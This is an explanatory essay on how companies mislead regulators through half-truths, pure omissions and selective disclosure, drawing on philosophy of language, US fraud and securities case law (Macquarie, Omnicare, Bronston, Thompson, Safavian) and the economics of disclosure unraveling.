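# Half-truths, omissions and selective disclosure to regulators

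## Lies, half-truths, omissions and selective disclosure

Before the 737 MAX entered service, Boeing told one part of the US Federal Aviation Administration that it had widened the conditions under which a piece of flight software could push the plane's nose down. It did not tell the part that was deciding how much training pilots would need.

Boeing admitted both facts in its January 2021 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Department of Justice. Some FAA officials certainly knew, but the officials who needed the fact for their own decision did not.

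Incomplete disclosure to a regulator means giving a government body true information while leaving out facts that bear on its decision. Some of this is harmless and even necessary, since no company can tell a regulator everything it knows, but some is fraud. The Boeing prosecutors listed "misleading statements, half-truths, and omissions" together, but a company that has done one of these has not necessarily done the others.

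### One failed test, four ways to hide it

Suppose a company that runs a chemical plant tests its pressure-relief valves ten times. The valves pass nine tests, but in the tenth a valve sticks. The company has to report to a government inspectorate, which does not know how many tests there were.

If the company writes that the valves passed every test, knowing that some failed, it lies. James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as stating to another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Philosophers disagree about the details. Thomas Carson, for example, thinks a frightened witness can lie on the stand without wanting to deceive anybody. But in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, he says that all reasonable definitions require the speaker to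 assert something insincerely. A company can mislead a regulator without making an insincere assertion.

The company instead writes, "The valves passed the following nine tests," and gives the date and result of each. Every word is true, and the inspector concludes that the valves are sound. This is a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because it leaves out a fact the reader needs to understand it correctly.

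Now suppose the company files only its annual report on waste water. Nobody has asked about valves, and the report does not mention them. The inspector still does not know about the tenth test, but that does not make anything in the waste-water report misleading. This is a pure omission, meaning silence that does not make anything the speaker said misleading. Whether the company has done anything wrong depends on whether it had a duty to disclose, a legal obligation to state a fact even if nobody asks for it.

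Finally, the company sends all ten results to the office that licenses equipment, but only the nine passing results to the office that sets the emergency training requirements for the plant's staff. This is selective disclosure, which means giving a fact to one recipient and withholding it from another whose decision depends on it. The term describes who received the fact, regardless of wording, so it overlaps with the other forms. Here the training office has received a half-truth. If the company had sent that office nothing, it would have combined selective disclosure with silence. In both versions the company can cite its full report to the licensing office as evidence of candor, which it could not do if it had hidden the failed result from everyone.

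Carson's definition of a half-truth in *Lying and Deception* (2010) is broader than the one above: a true statement that emphasizes facts favoring one interpretation of an issue and ignores or plays down facts favoring another. This covers a good deal of ordinary advocacy. In *The Ethics of Spin*, Manson imagines crime figures in which the overall rate has fallen by 1 percent, murder and rape have fallen by 2 percent and assault has risen by 2 percent. The government's press officer announces that crime has fallen yet again, while the opposition's press officer announces that the government is doing nothing to stop a rise in violent crime. Both statements are selective and fit Carson's definition. For Manson, whether either one also deceives depends on whether the press officer wants the audience to believe something false, for instance that every kind of crime has fallen.

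The narrower sense is more useful for dealings with regulators. Almost every license application is advocacy to some degree, so a term that covered all advocacy would not distinguish the valve report from an ordinary application.

### How a true sentence produces a false belief

The usual explanation comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, who coined the word "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without saying it. Grice observed that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate, and he divided that expectation into four maxims. Speakers are expected to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more (quantity), to say what is true and supported by adequate evidence (quality), to be relevant (relation), and to be clear and orderly (manner). The maxims describe what listeners must assume for conversation to work at all, and are not moral rules.

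A listener uses the maxims to get from what someone said to what the person meant. *Grice's System*, a course handout on the theory, lays this out as a piece of reasoning, and the inspector's version of it would go roughly as follows:

1. The company has listed nine tests, and the valves passed all of them.
2. The purpose of the report is to let the inspectorate judge whether the valves are safe.
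3. A failed test would matter more to that judgment than anything on the list.
4. A cooperative author would therefore have included a failed test.
5. So there was no failed test.

The company wrote only the first step. The inspector inferred the fifth by reading the report sensibly. The company broke the maxim of Quantity but strictly followed the maxim of Quality. If the inspector had known that there were ten tests, the same list would have revealed the failure, so what a statement implies depends partly on what its reader already knows.

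In Grice's best-known example, an omission informs the reader. A teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a philosophy post, and praises only his English and his attendance. The reader knows that the teacher could say more and that the occasion calls for more, and concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. The reader can infer this because the omission is noticeable, whereas nobody outside the company can tell that the valve report leaves anything out.

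Philosophers call making a true statement in order to deceive "paltering", or simply "misleading". In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, Saul (2021) uses an example to distinguish this from lying. Someone who falsely claims to be an expert on statistics lies, while someone who truthfully says, "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel," hoping the audience will infer that expertise, misleads.

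*Deception through Half-Truths* (2019) proves that an adversary can severely mislead an observer without falsifying anything. The adversary in its model can only hide some of the facts about a system's present state from an observer who takes the visible facts at face value and tries to predict the next state. For most reasonable measures of the distance between two probability distributions, there are systems in which hiding facts pushes the observer's forecast as far from the correct one as the measure allows. The theorem does not show that such systems are common.

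*Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment on political news, in which false claims were no more persuasive than accurate but slanted ones. The finding carries over only loosely to regulators, because trained officials reading technical files are a different audience from the general public.

### Causing a false belief and letting one stand

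Implicature explains half-truths well, but it explains silence less well because there may be no statement to interpret. In their 1977 article *The Intent to Deceive*, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan distinguished deception by commission, which means causing the false belief, from deception by omission, which means allowing it. They also listed four possible results: the victim may acquire a false belief, keep one he would otherwise have given up, lose a true belief, or never gain a true belief. Each result can come about by commission or by omission, which makes eight kinds of deception.

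The half-truth about the valves is commission because the company wrote something that gave the inspector a false belief. For an example of omission, suppose instead that the valves passed every test last year and the company truthfully reported this, but this year one sticks. The company lets the inspectorate go on believing that the valves are sound. Nobody has said anything misleading, but the inspectorate now has a false belief that the company helped to create and could correct with an email. Lawyers discuss this as a duty to correct, which is an obligation to revise an earlier statement on learning that it was wrong or has become misleading.

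Mahon doubts that all eight kinds are deception. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he argues that keeping someone from a true belief leaves that person ignorant, which is different from being mistaken. Someone who does not know the capital of Estonia need not believe that it is Riga. This seems right, and it gives a practical test for silence. An inspector who has never thought about the valves is ignorant, but if she wrongly believes that they passed, it is fair to ask who is responsible for her mistake.

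When people expect to be told of any bad news, silence can imply that there is none. Mahon describes a California case, *People v. Meza* (1987), in which a prospective juror did not raise his hand when the court questioned the panel. The court took his silence as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. Carson argues more generally that withholding information can amount to deception where there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it. His example is a tax adviser who knows of an exemption that would save her client a lot of money but does not mention it, so the client concludes that there is nothing more to save.

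Mahon objected to this in *Lying and Deception*, his review of Carson's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He granted that the adviser had an obligation to speak, but argued that it does not follow that she intended her client to believe anything false. She might have been lazy or have forgotten. Similarly, a reporting rule can establish that a company ought to have sent the tenth result, but not why it didn't.

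### Whether misleading is better than lying

Most people feel that the company with the list of nine passes has behaved less badly than a company that claims a clean record outright. Jonathan Adler defended a version of this view in a 1997 article, *Lying, Deceiving, or Falsely Implicating*. His case rests largely on what one can reasonably demand of speakers. A rule against asserting what you believe to be false is clear and easy to keep, since a speaker can nearly always say less. It would be much harder to keep a rule against ever leaving a false impression, because listeners draw all sorts of conclusions and no speaker can control them all. Someone who takes care to remain truthful in a difficult position also still shows some respect for the rule on which assertion depends.

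A cruder argument, often made alongside Adler's, holds that a liar is wholly responsible for the false belief, whereas a misled listener drew the inference himself and so shares the blame. Adler and Jennifer Saul, the philosopher of language whose United Nations example appears above, both saw the weakness in this. Listeners have to assume that a speaker is cooperating in order to have a conversation. A victim's share in an outcome also does not reliably reduce the wrong, just as an unlocked door does not excuse a burglar.

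Saul (2012) concluded in *Just go ahead and lie* that misleading is no better than lying, all else being equal. A person who feels the need to deceive might as well lie, "except in certain very special contexts". A hostile cross-examination is plausibly one such context, because the lawyer expects evasion, notices it and can ask again.

Rees (2014) argued in *Better lie!* that misleading is generally worse than lying because it exploits a greater trust. A liar needs the listener only to accept the words, while a misleader also needs the listener to infer in good faith what the speaker must have meant. Sam Berstler has argued, by contrast, that liars treat the other members of their linguistic community unfairly and misleaders do not. Viebahn replied that some lies involve no such unfairness, and that fairness is not the only moral difference between the two. The question remains open. Barber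 (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, complained that philosophers had focused on this contrast and overlooked the broader category of dishonest speech, which matters a good deal in law and politics.

### What a regulator has to take on trust

A regulator cannot watch a company build an airplane or run a plant from day to day, so it works mostly from what the company submits, such as test results, design descriptions, incident reports and answers to questions. The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG) was mainly responsible for the agency's decision on pilot training for the 737 MAX. According to the facts Boeing accepted in its settlement with the Department of Justice, two of the company's pilots understood that the AEG relied on their team to identify and hand over everything relevant to that decision. The AEG therefore depended on Boeing both for the facts and for deciding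 which facts were relevant.

This dependence weakens the case for judging the misleader less harshly than the liar. Adler's argument is most persuasive between people who can look after themselves. Regulators are less able to do so than their experts, legal powers and freedom to ask questions suggest, because an official has to know that there is something to ask about. A cross-examiner can hear a witness dodge a question, but an inspector with nine clean results sees no reason to ask for a tenth. Rees's point about trust is also especially strong here, because an inspectorate that stopped assuming its submissions were complete would have to repeat every test itself, and none has the staff to do that.

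Adler's worry about heavy rules still applies. A company that feared punishment for every unintended inference the regulator might draw would send it everything, and the regulator would be almost as likely to miss a failed test on page 9,000 as one left out. The sensible response is to limit the obligation to facts that could matter to the decision, which is broadly what the law tries to do.

Regulators also usually split their work into several decisions. For a new airplane, the FAA had to decide whether the design met airworthiness standards and how much training pilots would need. Separate groups with different reporting lines made these two decisions. A fact that is a detail to one group may be decisive for the other, which learns of it only if someone passes it on. An agency can therefore have known a fact even though nobody making the relevant decision knew it.

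Any incomplete submission, whether it concerns a valve, an airplane or an AI model, raises the same questions:

1. What exactly did the company say, and was it true?
2. What would a reasonable reader in the regulator's position have taken it to mean?
3. Who received it, and what was that person or office deciding?
4. Could the missing fact have changed the decision? Lawyers call this capacity materiality, and the exact test varies from one law to another.
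5. What did the people behind the submission know when they made it, and what did they learn afterwards, while there was still time to correct it?

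## When silence becomes a misstatement in the law of fraud

American law starts from the rule that people need not volunteer what they know in business dealings. The rule goes back to *Laidlaw v. Organ*, an 1817 Supreme Court case. *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure* (Langevoort, 2025) introduces the subject with this case. A merchant named Organ learned that the War of 1812 was over, which was sure to push up the price of tobacco. He bought a large amount from another merchant, Laidlaw, without telling him the news. Chief Justice Marshall held that Organ had no duty to tell him. But Laidlaw had asked whether there was any news about the tobacco market, and Organ had apparently kept quiet. Marshall sent that part of the dispute back to the lower court to reconsider whether Organ had "imposed" on Laidlaw.

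The later law largely follows the same two steps. According to Azmat (2025), in *Doing Things With Half-Truths*, contract and tort law impose no freestanding duty to disclose, but anyone who chooses to share information must add enough to keep it from misleading.

At common law, a chemical company that files only a waste-water report commits no fraud by keeping quiet about a valve, while a company that lists nine passes and leaves out a failure may well commit fraud. But statements to the government also fall under various statutes. Some cover half-truths, some cover only false statements, and a few cover silence, so the same submission can be unlawful under one statute and lawful under another.

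### The common-law rule

The standard rule on half-truths is in section 529 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. A statement that is true as far as it goes is still a fraudulent misrepresentation if the person making it knows or believes that it is materially misleading because it leaves out a qualifying fact. The *Restatement*'s example is a prospectus that accurately gives a manufacturer's assets, bonds and earnings but omits its floating debt (short-term borrowing).

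Section 551 deals with silence. A person who fails to disclose a fact in a business transaction is liable as though he had denied that fact, but only if he had a duty to disclose it. That duty arises when:

- the two parties have a relationship of trust, such as trustee and beneficiary;
- he has made a partial or ambiguous statement that would mislead without the fact;
- he learns something that makes an earlier statement untrue or misleading, although it was true, or he believed it, when he made it;
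- he said something false without expecting anyone to act on it, and then finds out that the other party is about to;
- the other party is mistaken about a fact basic to the transaction and would reasonably expect to hear the truth, because of their relationship, the customs of the trade or other circumstances.

The duty about partial statements largely overlaps with section 529, but section 551 requires reasonable care, so a defendant can be liable for carelessness as well as dishonesty. *Negligent Nondisclosure* states that a defendant who discloses some facts and negligently omits others is liable if the result creates a false impression. The duty about basic mistakes comes closest to a general duty to speak, which is why the drafters qualified it so heavily.

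The Restatement is not a statute, and courts adopt it piecemeal. According to an article on JD Supra, the Texas Supreme Court has neither adopted nor rejected section 551. The two sections apply mainly by analogy to a regulator reviewing a license application, because the regulator is not a party to an ordinary business deal. They still matter because federal courts usually give the word "fraud" in a statute its common-law meaning.

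Two Massachusetts cases about house sales show how the law distinguishes silence from a half-truth. In *Swinton v. Whitinsville Savings Bank* (1942), a bank sold a house without telling the buyer about termites it knew were there. The state's highest court held that the buyer had no claim. In *Kannavos v. Annino* (1969), the sellers advertised the rental income from a house's apartments but did not mention that converting the house into apartments had violated zoning rules. The same court held the sellers liable because "half-truths may be as actionable as whole lies", even though the buyer could have looked up the zoning in public records.

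The best-known American example is *Junius Construction Co. v. Cohen*, which Benjamin Cardozo decided for New York's highest court in 1931. The seller of a plot of land told the buyer about two streets that the city planned to build but left out a third, which would have cut the plot in two. Cardozo wrote that someone who starts listing planned streets "could not fairly stop halfway", giving the unimportant ones and keeping back the one that matters. By naming two streets, the seller had implied that no others would seriously affect the land's value. Cardozo did not decide whether the seller had to mention planned streets at all.

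The list of nine valve tests works in the same way, even though the company might have had no duty at common law to send any results.

Langevoort favors a strong half-truth rule but admits that it is puzzling between strangers. A buyer knows that the seller wants a high price, so it is unclear why he should assume anything beyond the seller's exact words. Langevoort argues that the rule makes sense where there are grounds for trust and no obvious bargaining, because it saves people from having to ask whether anything was left out. He thinks this applies to investors reading company reports, who often have no practical way to check that the reports are complete. The same reasoning fits regulators, since an applicant for a license is supposed to inform the regulator rather than bargain with it.

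### Macquarie and the child who ate the cake

The clearest modern ruling on the difference between half-truths and pure omissions comes from a securities case involving Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation. Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids in large tanks. One of the liquids, No. 6 fuel oil, typically contains close to 3 percent sulfur. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, adopted a 0.5 percent cap on sulfur in ships' fuel, starting in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 oil was shrinking, and its share price fell about 41 percent.

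An investor, Moab Partners, sued under Rule 10b-5(b) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule prohibits untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also prohibits omitting a material fact needed to keep "the statements made" from being misleading. Moab pointed to a separate regulation, Item 303, which requires companies to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their income. A federal appeals court accepted that violating Item 303 could be enough to support Moab's claim.

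In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a pure omission does not violate Rule 10b-5(b). Justice Sotomayor wrote that a pure omission occurs when a speaker says nothing in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning, while a half-truth is a statement that leaves out a fact needed to qualify it. She compared a child who does not tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them that he had dessert. Only the second child has said something that the missing fact makes misleading. Because the rule refers to "statements made", a plaintiff must identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

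Sotomayor also compared the rule with section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the registration statement a company files before selling securities to the public. Section 11 imposes liability for false or misleading statements and, separately, for leaving out a fact "required to be stated therein". Congress therefore knew how to impose liability for pure omissions, but Rule 10b-5(b) has no similar wording.

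Moab and the federal government reasonably replied that investors know Item 303 requires companies to describe all such trends, so they will take a report that does not mention one to mean that none exists. The Court rejected this argument because it would make "statements made" meaningless and turn every missing item into a half-truth, which would make the extra words in section 11 redundant.

Langevoort thinks the Court assumed away the real dispute. If a company's report describes two serious threats to its business under the right heading and leaves out a third, he sees no real difference between that company and the seller who named two streets. A reader of either list would assume it was complete. He concedes that a company which openly refuses to answer Item 303 deceives nobody, since investors know that something is missing.

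His argument is strong where a form asks for a list and the company supplies only part of it. Nor does it make section 11's extra words redundant, because they would still cover a company that skipped the subject altogether. The Court did not reject this version. In a footnote, it declined to say what counts as "statements made" or when a statement is misleading as a half-truth. Langevoort nevertheless expects defendants to argue that an omitted fact must concern the same subject as something in the report, and he cites two appeals court decisions that applied *Macquarie* narrowly soon afterwards.

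The ruling limits private lawsuits more than it limits the SEC, which can still enforce Item 303 directly. But Langevoort notes that the heavier civil penalties require proof of fraud.

A later case concerned a warning about something that had already happened. In its annual report filed in February 2017, Facebook warned investors that improper access to users' data could harm its business. Investors alleged that it already knew the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. Two of three judges on a federal appeals court let the claim go ahead. The third thought no reasonable investor would read a warning about future breaches as a promise that none had happened. The Supreme Court heard argument in November 2024 and dismissed the case without deciding it. The majority seems right to me only if the company knew enough for "could" to be misleading, which the law also requires.

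*On the disclosure of half-truths and the duty to update*, a theoretical paper in *Management Science*, found that managers in its model disclosed a broader range of their private information under an expansive definition of half-truths than under a narrow one. One might expect a broad definition to make companies say less, since every statement would carry more risk. The model concerns securities markets and may not carry over to safety regulators.

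### Opinions that leave out their basis

Companies often give regulators conclusions instead of facts, such as "we believe the design is safe". *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) is the leading case on whether an honest opinion can mislead. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over payments from drug manufacturers, and investors sued under section 11. The investors alleged that the company had left out doubts among its own lawyers, not that its managers had lied about their belief.

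Justice Kagan, writing for the Supreme Court, held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead, because a reasonable reader may take it to imply something about how the speaker reached it. If a company writes that it believes its conduct is lawful, investors will probably assume that it has consulted a lawyer and does not know of any disagreement from the federal government. The opinion could therefore be misleading if the company omits that it consulted no lawyer, or that it knows the government disagrees.

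A company that states an opinion does not have to disclose everything that points the other way. In Kagan's example, one junior lawyer doubts that a practice is legal, while six senior colleagues approve it. Investors know that opinions involve weighing evidence, so leaving out the junior lawyer's view need not mislead them. A plaintiff has to identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable reader would have assumed. Kagan called this "no small task", a phrase that Langevoort regrets because it makes ordinary half-truth liability sound exotic.

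*Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), in which a federal appeals court applied *Omnicare* to Rule 10b-5, shows how much a company can leave out when it states an opinion. The drug company Sanofi had said it was optimistic that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would approve a multiple sclerosis drug, but had not told investors that FDA staff had repeatedly expressed concern about the design of its trials. The court found no half-truth because the investors were sophisticated and knew that companies and the FDA discuss such problems, and because the concerns did not contradict Sanofi's optimism.

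Whether an opinion in a safety submission is misleading depends on what basis the regulator would expect it to have. "We believe the valves are safe" would probably mislead if nobody had tested them, or if the company's own test team had concluded that they were dangerous. Disagreement from one engineer out of seven would probably not be enough to make the statement misleading.

### Statutes that cover only falsehood

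Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was answering creditors' questions under oath after his company entered bankruptcy. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston replied that the company had held an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but Bronston himself had held an account in Geneva for nearly five years.

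A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Federal perjury law applies to a witness who states something he does not believe to be true, and Bronston believed what he said. The Court assumed that he might have meant to mislead, but held that this made no difference. It reasoned that the lawyer should notice when a witness dodges a question and ask it again.

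That reasoning depends on the setting, since a regulator reading a written submission often has no evasive answer to notice.

The Supreme Court drew a similar line for statements to a financial regulator in *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson, a former Chicago alderman, had borrowed $110,000, then $20,000 and then $89,000 from the same bank. After the bank failed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, took over collecting the debt. Its loan servicer sent him an invoice for $269,120.58, including interest. On a recorded call, Thompson disputed the balance and said he had "no idea where the 269 number comes from". He said he had borrowed money and thought the amount was $110,000.

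Prosecutors charged Thompson under 18 U.S.C. § 1014, which makes it a crime to knowingly make a false statement to influence the FDIC's action on a loan. Thompson argued that he had told the truth because he had borrowed $110,000, and later borrowed more. The lower courts saw no need to decide whether his statement was false, because they read the statute to cover misleading statements too. Howe reported in *Court rules for former Chicago alderman on "false statement" charges* that Thompson had already served four months in prison by the time the Supreme Court ruled.

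Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a unanimous Court, held that "false" means "not true". A surgeon who says he has done a hundred operations of a certain kind may mislead a patient if 99 of those earlier patients died, but his statement is true. Many other federal statutes use both "false" and "misleading", and "misleading" would be redundant if "false" already covered it.

The Court did not decide whether Thompson's statements were false. It sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether a reasonable jury could find them false in the actual exchange. Both sides agreed that context matters, and Thompson conceded that his words would have been false as an answer to a question such as "did you borrow $269,000?" According to FDIC contractors' notes, he also said on a second call that the $110,000 was for home improvement, and his lawyer did not defend that statement as true.

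This makes the line between false and misleading less clear than the opinion's examples suggest. Context can help establish what a person asserted, but after *Bronston* it cannot make everything a listener reasonably infers part of the assertion. "Nine valves passed" is true on its own. As an answer to "what were the results of all your tests?", it might be a false claim that there were only nine results, or an evasive answer that the inspector should have followed up. Regulators who ask careful questions leave less room for this kind of argument.

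The law firm Cadwalader suggested in *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements From False Statement Liability* that defendants might try to extend *Thompson* to other statutes, and some already have. A jury convicted Anne Pramaggiore, a former chief executive of the Illinois electricity company ComEd, and the lobbyist Michael McClain over payments to associates of the speaker of the Illinois House. Some of the charges concerned falsifying company records. The two argued on appeal that the records were at most misleading, and so not false.

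In *United States v. Pramaggiore*, Judge Kirsch (2026) overturned the convictions because of faulty jury instructions. But he rejected the argument that the records could not be called false, and left the government free to retry the case. Some of the contracts and invoices simply omitted the subcontractors who were receiving money. Prosecutors said others described work nobody had done, which would be an ordinary lie. The case therefore does not settle whether an omission alone can falsify a record.

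### Asking an official for advice

David Safavian was chief of staff at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages property for the federal government. In 2002 his friend Jack Abramoff, a lobbyist, invited him on a golf trip to Scotland by private jet. Safavian emailed the agency's lawyers to ask whether he could accept the flight. He wrote that his host was a lobbyist but had "no business before GSA". He did not mention that Abramoff had been asking him about two GSA properties, or that he had been helping him, at one point by editing Abramoff's letters to the agency. An ethics officer told Safavian he could accept the flight.

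A jury found that Safavian had illegally concealed this help from the ethics officer and later from an investigator. The charge was under 18 U.S.C. § 1001(a)(1), which covers anyone who "falsifies, conceals, or covers up by any trick, scheme, or device a material fact" in a federal matter. On appeal, the government argued that a person who starts speaking to an agency, whether to seek government action or to answer questions, must disclose all relevant facts.

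In *United States v. Safavian*, Judge Randolph (2008) rejected that argument. A concealment offense requires a legal duty to disclose, and Safavian had none. He did not have to ask for advice or follow it. The ethics rules protect an employee from discipline if he discloses everything and relies on the answer, but they do not make it a crime to disclose less. The government also relied on general standards of conduct for federal employees, which Randolph found too vague to warn anyone that silence about a particular fact was criminal. Courts had based such duties on specific requirements to disclose specific information. Randolph wrote that the statute did not make people choose "between saying everything and saying nothing".

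So a person who asks an official for advice cannot be prosecuted for concealment merely for failing to volunteer every relevant fact. This is sensible, because otherwise people would be afraid to ask. But the ruling protects them less than it might appear to.

Prosecutors separately charged that Safavian's statement that Abramoff had no business with GSA was false. Safavian argued that contracting specialists use "having business" with GSA to mean having a contract, and Abramoff had none. Randolph held that literal truth would be a complete defense to the charges under § 1001(a)(1), and that the trial judge should have let an expert testify about this usage. But he noted that it might not be a complete defense to obstructing an investigation, since Congress had defined that offense to include misleading statements and withholding information.

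A second jury found Safavian guilty on four of five counts. The appeals court affirmed in 2011, in an unsigned opinion available on Leagle. In *U.S. v. Safavian* (2011), the Office of Government Ethics describes both what he told the agency about Abramoff and what he left out.

Under the common-law test, his email looks like a half-truth even if he meant "business" in the narrow sense. An ethics officer asking about a lobbyist's gift needs to know whether the lobbyist wants something from the agency, and "no business before GSA" suggests that he does not. That statement, not the request for advice, would create the duty to add the missing fact. Similarly, a company that asks a regulator an informal question can say little, but should be careful with reassuring statements. Formal applications are different where a rule specifies what they must contain.

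### Honest statements that turn out to be wrong

Fraud normally requires a guilty state of mind. At common law, a speaker has one if he knows the statement is false, or if he lacks the confidence or the basis he claims to have. An engineer who certifies that "all tests passed" without looking at the results may commit fraud even if he hopes the statement is true, but one who checked carefully and made a mistake does not.

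A speaker who makes an honest mistake can become liable if he discovers it and stays silent, because section 551 includes a duty to correct. In the drafters' example, a breeder tells a buyer that a mare is in foal, learns that she has miscarried, and sells her without mentioning it. The law treats him as though he had known the truth when he spoke. A practice guide, *Fraud by Non-Disclosure*, also lists such new information among the circumstances that create a duty to speak.

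In the English case *With v. O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor selling his practice truthfully told the buyers in January that it brought in about £2,000 a year. By the time they signed the contract in May, he had been ill and most of his patients had gone elsewhere. The court let the buyers undo the purchase because he had not told them about the change.

Under section 551, the common-law duty to disclose applies only until the transaction is complete. Courts have also narrowed the duty in securities cases. Many distinguish a "duty to correct" statements that were wrong when made from a "duty to update" statements that later events made misleading, and they are much less willing to impose a duty to update.

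In *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001), Abbott filed its annual report a few days before the FDA sent the company a letter threatening serious consequences for manufacturing violations. Investors argued that Abbott should have amended the report. Judge Frank Easterbrook held that it did not have to, because the letter did not show that the report had been wrong when Abbott filed it, and companies have no duty to disclose news continuously.

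That makes sense for an annual report, which describes a company on a particular date, but it is less convincing for a statement that a regulator is still using to make a decision. If a valve sticks in March while the inspectorate is considering a truthful report from January, the company knows that the official is about to rely on information that is no longer true, much as the doctor's buyers were. Once the inspectorate has decided, the common-law duty is much weaker, and a continuing obligation will usually have to come from the license or a regulation.

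### When one employee knows and another speaks

All this assumes that the person who made the statement also knew the missing fact, which is often untrue in a large company. A test engineer may know that the tenth valve stuck, while the colleague who writes to the inspectorate has received only nine results.

*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the leading case for adding together what a company's employees know. A customer made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 each, using several checks for smaller amounts each time. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, but the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another knew a second part and a third knew the rest, then the bank knew them all. The jury convicted the bank, and the appeals court approved the instruction. It reasoned that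 companies divide work among their employees, and should not avoid liability because no single employee knew everything.

Later courts have been reluctant to apply the collective knowledge doctrine to fraud. Science Applications International Corporation advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for reusing slightly radioactive material, and had promised to avoid and report conflicts of interest. The government sued it under the False Claims Act, which imposes civil liability for knowingly false or fraudulent claims for federal money. The judge instructed the jury on collective knowledge, and the jury found against the company. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the False Claims Act part of the verdict. It objected to proving a guilty state of mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge from employees who might never have spoken to each other.

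The main argument for aggregating employees' knowledge is that if only the author's knowledge counts, a company has a reason to keep the author ignorant. An inspectorate is also no better off when the engineer, rather than the author, knows the missing facts. The argument against aggregation is that fraud requires dishonesty, and the combined knowledge of two honest employees does not amount to dishonesty. A company that fails to pass information along may be badly run, but the law already classes that failure as negligence.

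The facts of *Bank of New England* help reconcile the cases. The bank had a duty to file a report, so it was natural to ask what the bank as a whole knew about the transactions. Fraud depends on whether someone meant to deceive or recklessly ignored the risk of doing so, and combining what different employees knew does not show that any of them did. The False Claims Act also covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a manager who arranges not to hear bad news is still covered.

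Courts have also taken a middle position. In a 2008 securities case against Tellabs, Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. One could infer that someone senior enough to know the truth had approved the announcement, without knowing which executive was responsible. In 2014 another appeals court, in a different lawsuit against Omnicare, considered the knowledge of the person who made a statement, anyone who supplied information for it, reviewed it or approved it, and senior managers who tolerated it afterwards.

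This seems a better approach than either extreme. If the engineer checked the list of nine tests before it went out and said nothing, his knowledge should count against the company. If he never saw it, the company has probably not committed fraud, although it may have broken a rule that required a complete report. If he reads it the following week and tells his manager, the company now knows its statement is misleading, and the duty to correct becomes relevant.

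The table shows how far each law reaches, assuming that its other requirements, such as knowledge or materiality, are met where they apply.

| Law | Lies | Half-truths | Pure omissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common-law fraud | Yes | Yes | Only with a duty to disclose |
| SEC Rule 10b-5(b) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Section 11 of the Securities Act (registration statements) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the law required the company to state the fact |
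| Federal perjury law | Yes | No, if the answer is literally true | No |
| 18 U.S.C. § 1014 (statements to influence the FDIC and certain lenders) | Yes | Only if the statement is also false in context | No |
| 18 U.S.C. § 1001(a)(1) (concealment from the federal government) | Yes, if part of a trick, scheme or device | Literal truth is a defense to a falsity charge; concealment requires a duty to disclose | Only with a specific duty to disclose and a trick, scheme or device |
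| 18 U.S.C. § 1505 (obstructing federal proceedings) | Yes | Yes, if made with an improper purpose | Possibly, since the definition includes withholding information with an improper purpose |

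## Why readers fail to notice what was left out

Most of these laws help a regulator only after someone has found the missing fact. Regulators would do better to notice the gap before deciding, and a well-known argument in economics suggests this should be easy. Companies like to report good news and keep quiet about bad news. Regulators know this, so they should assume the worst about anything a company could have reported and didn't.

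### Why silence should give a company away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument in 1981, and economists call it unraveling. Suppose that pressure-relief valves come in five equally common levels of quality, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Each company knows the level of its own valves and can either prove it to the inspectorate at no cost or say nothing, but it cannot lie. The inspectorate tries to rate every company accurately, and every company wants the highest rating.

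If no company discloses its quality, the inspectorate can only give them all the average rating, which is 3. Companies at levels 4 and 5 can do better by proving their quality, so they do. That lowers the average among the companies that stay silent, which gives the best of them a reason to disclose too, and so on.

| Round | Levels still silent | Rating for silence | Who gains by disclosing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
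| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Nobody |

By the end, only the worst companies are silent, and the inspectorate knows from their silence that they are the worst, even though no law has forced any company to disclose.

Montero and Sheth (2019) explain in *Naivety about hidden information* that the argument works only if readers hold correct beliefs about whatever remains hidden and treat it with "extreme scepticism". The inspectorate has to know that the fact exists and that the company has it, and then infer the worst from its absence. This is feasible for a single familiar score but much harder for a technical submission.

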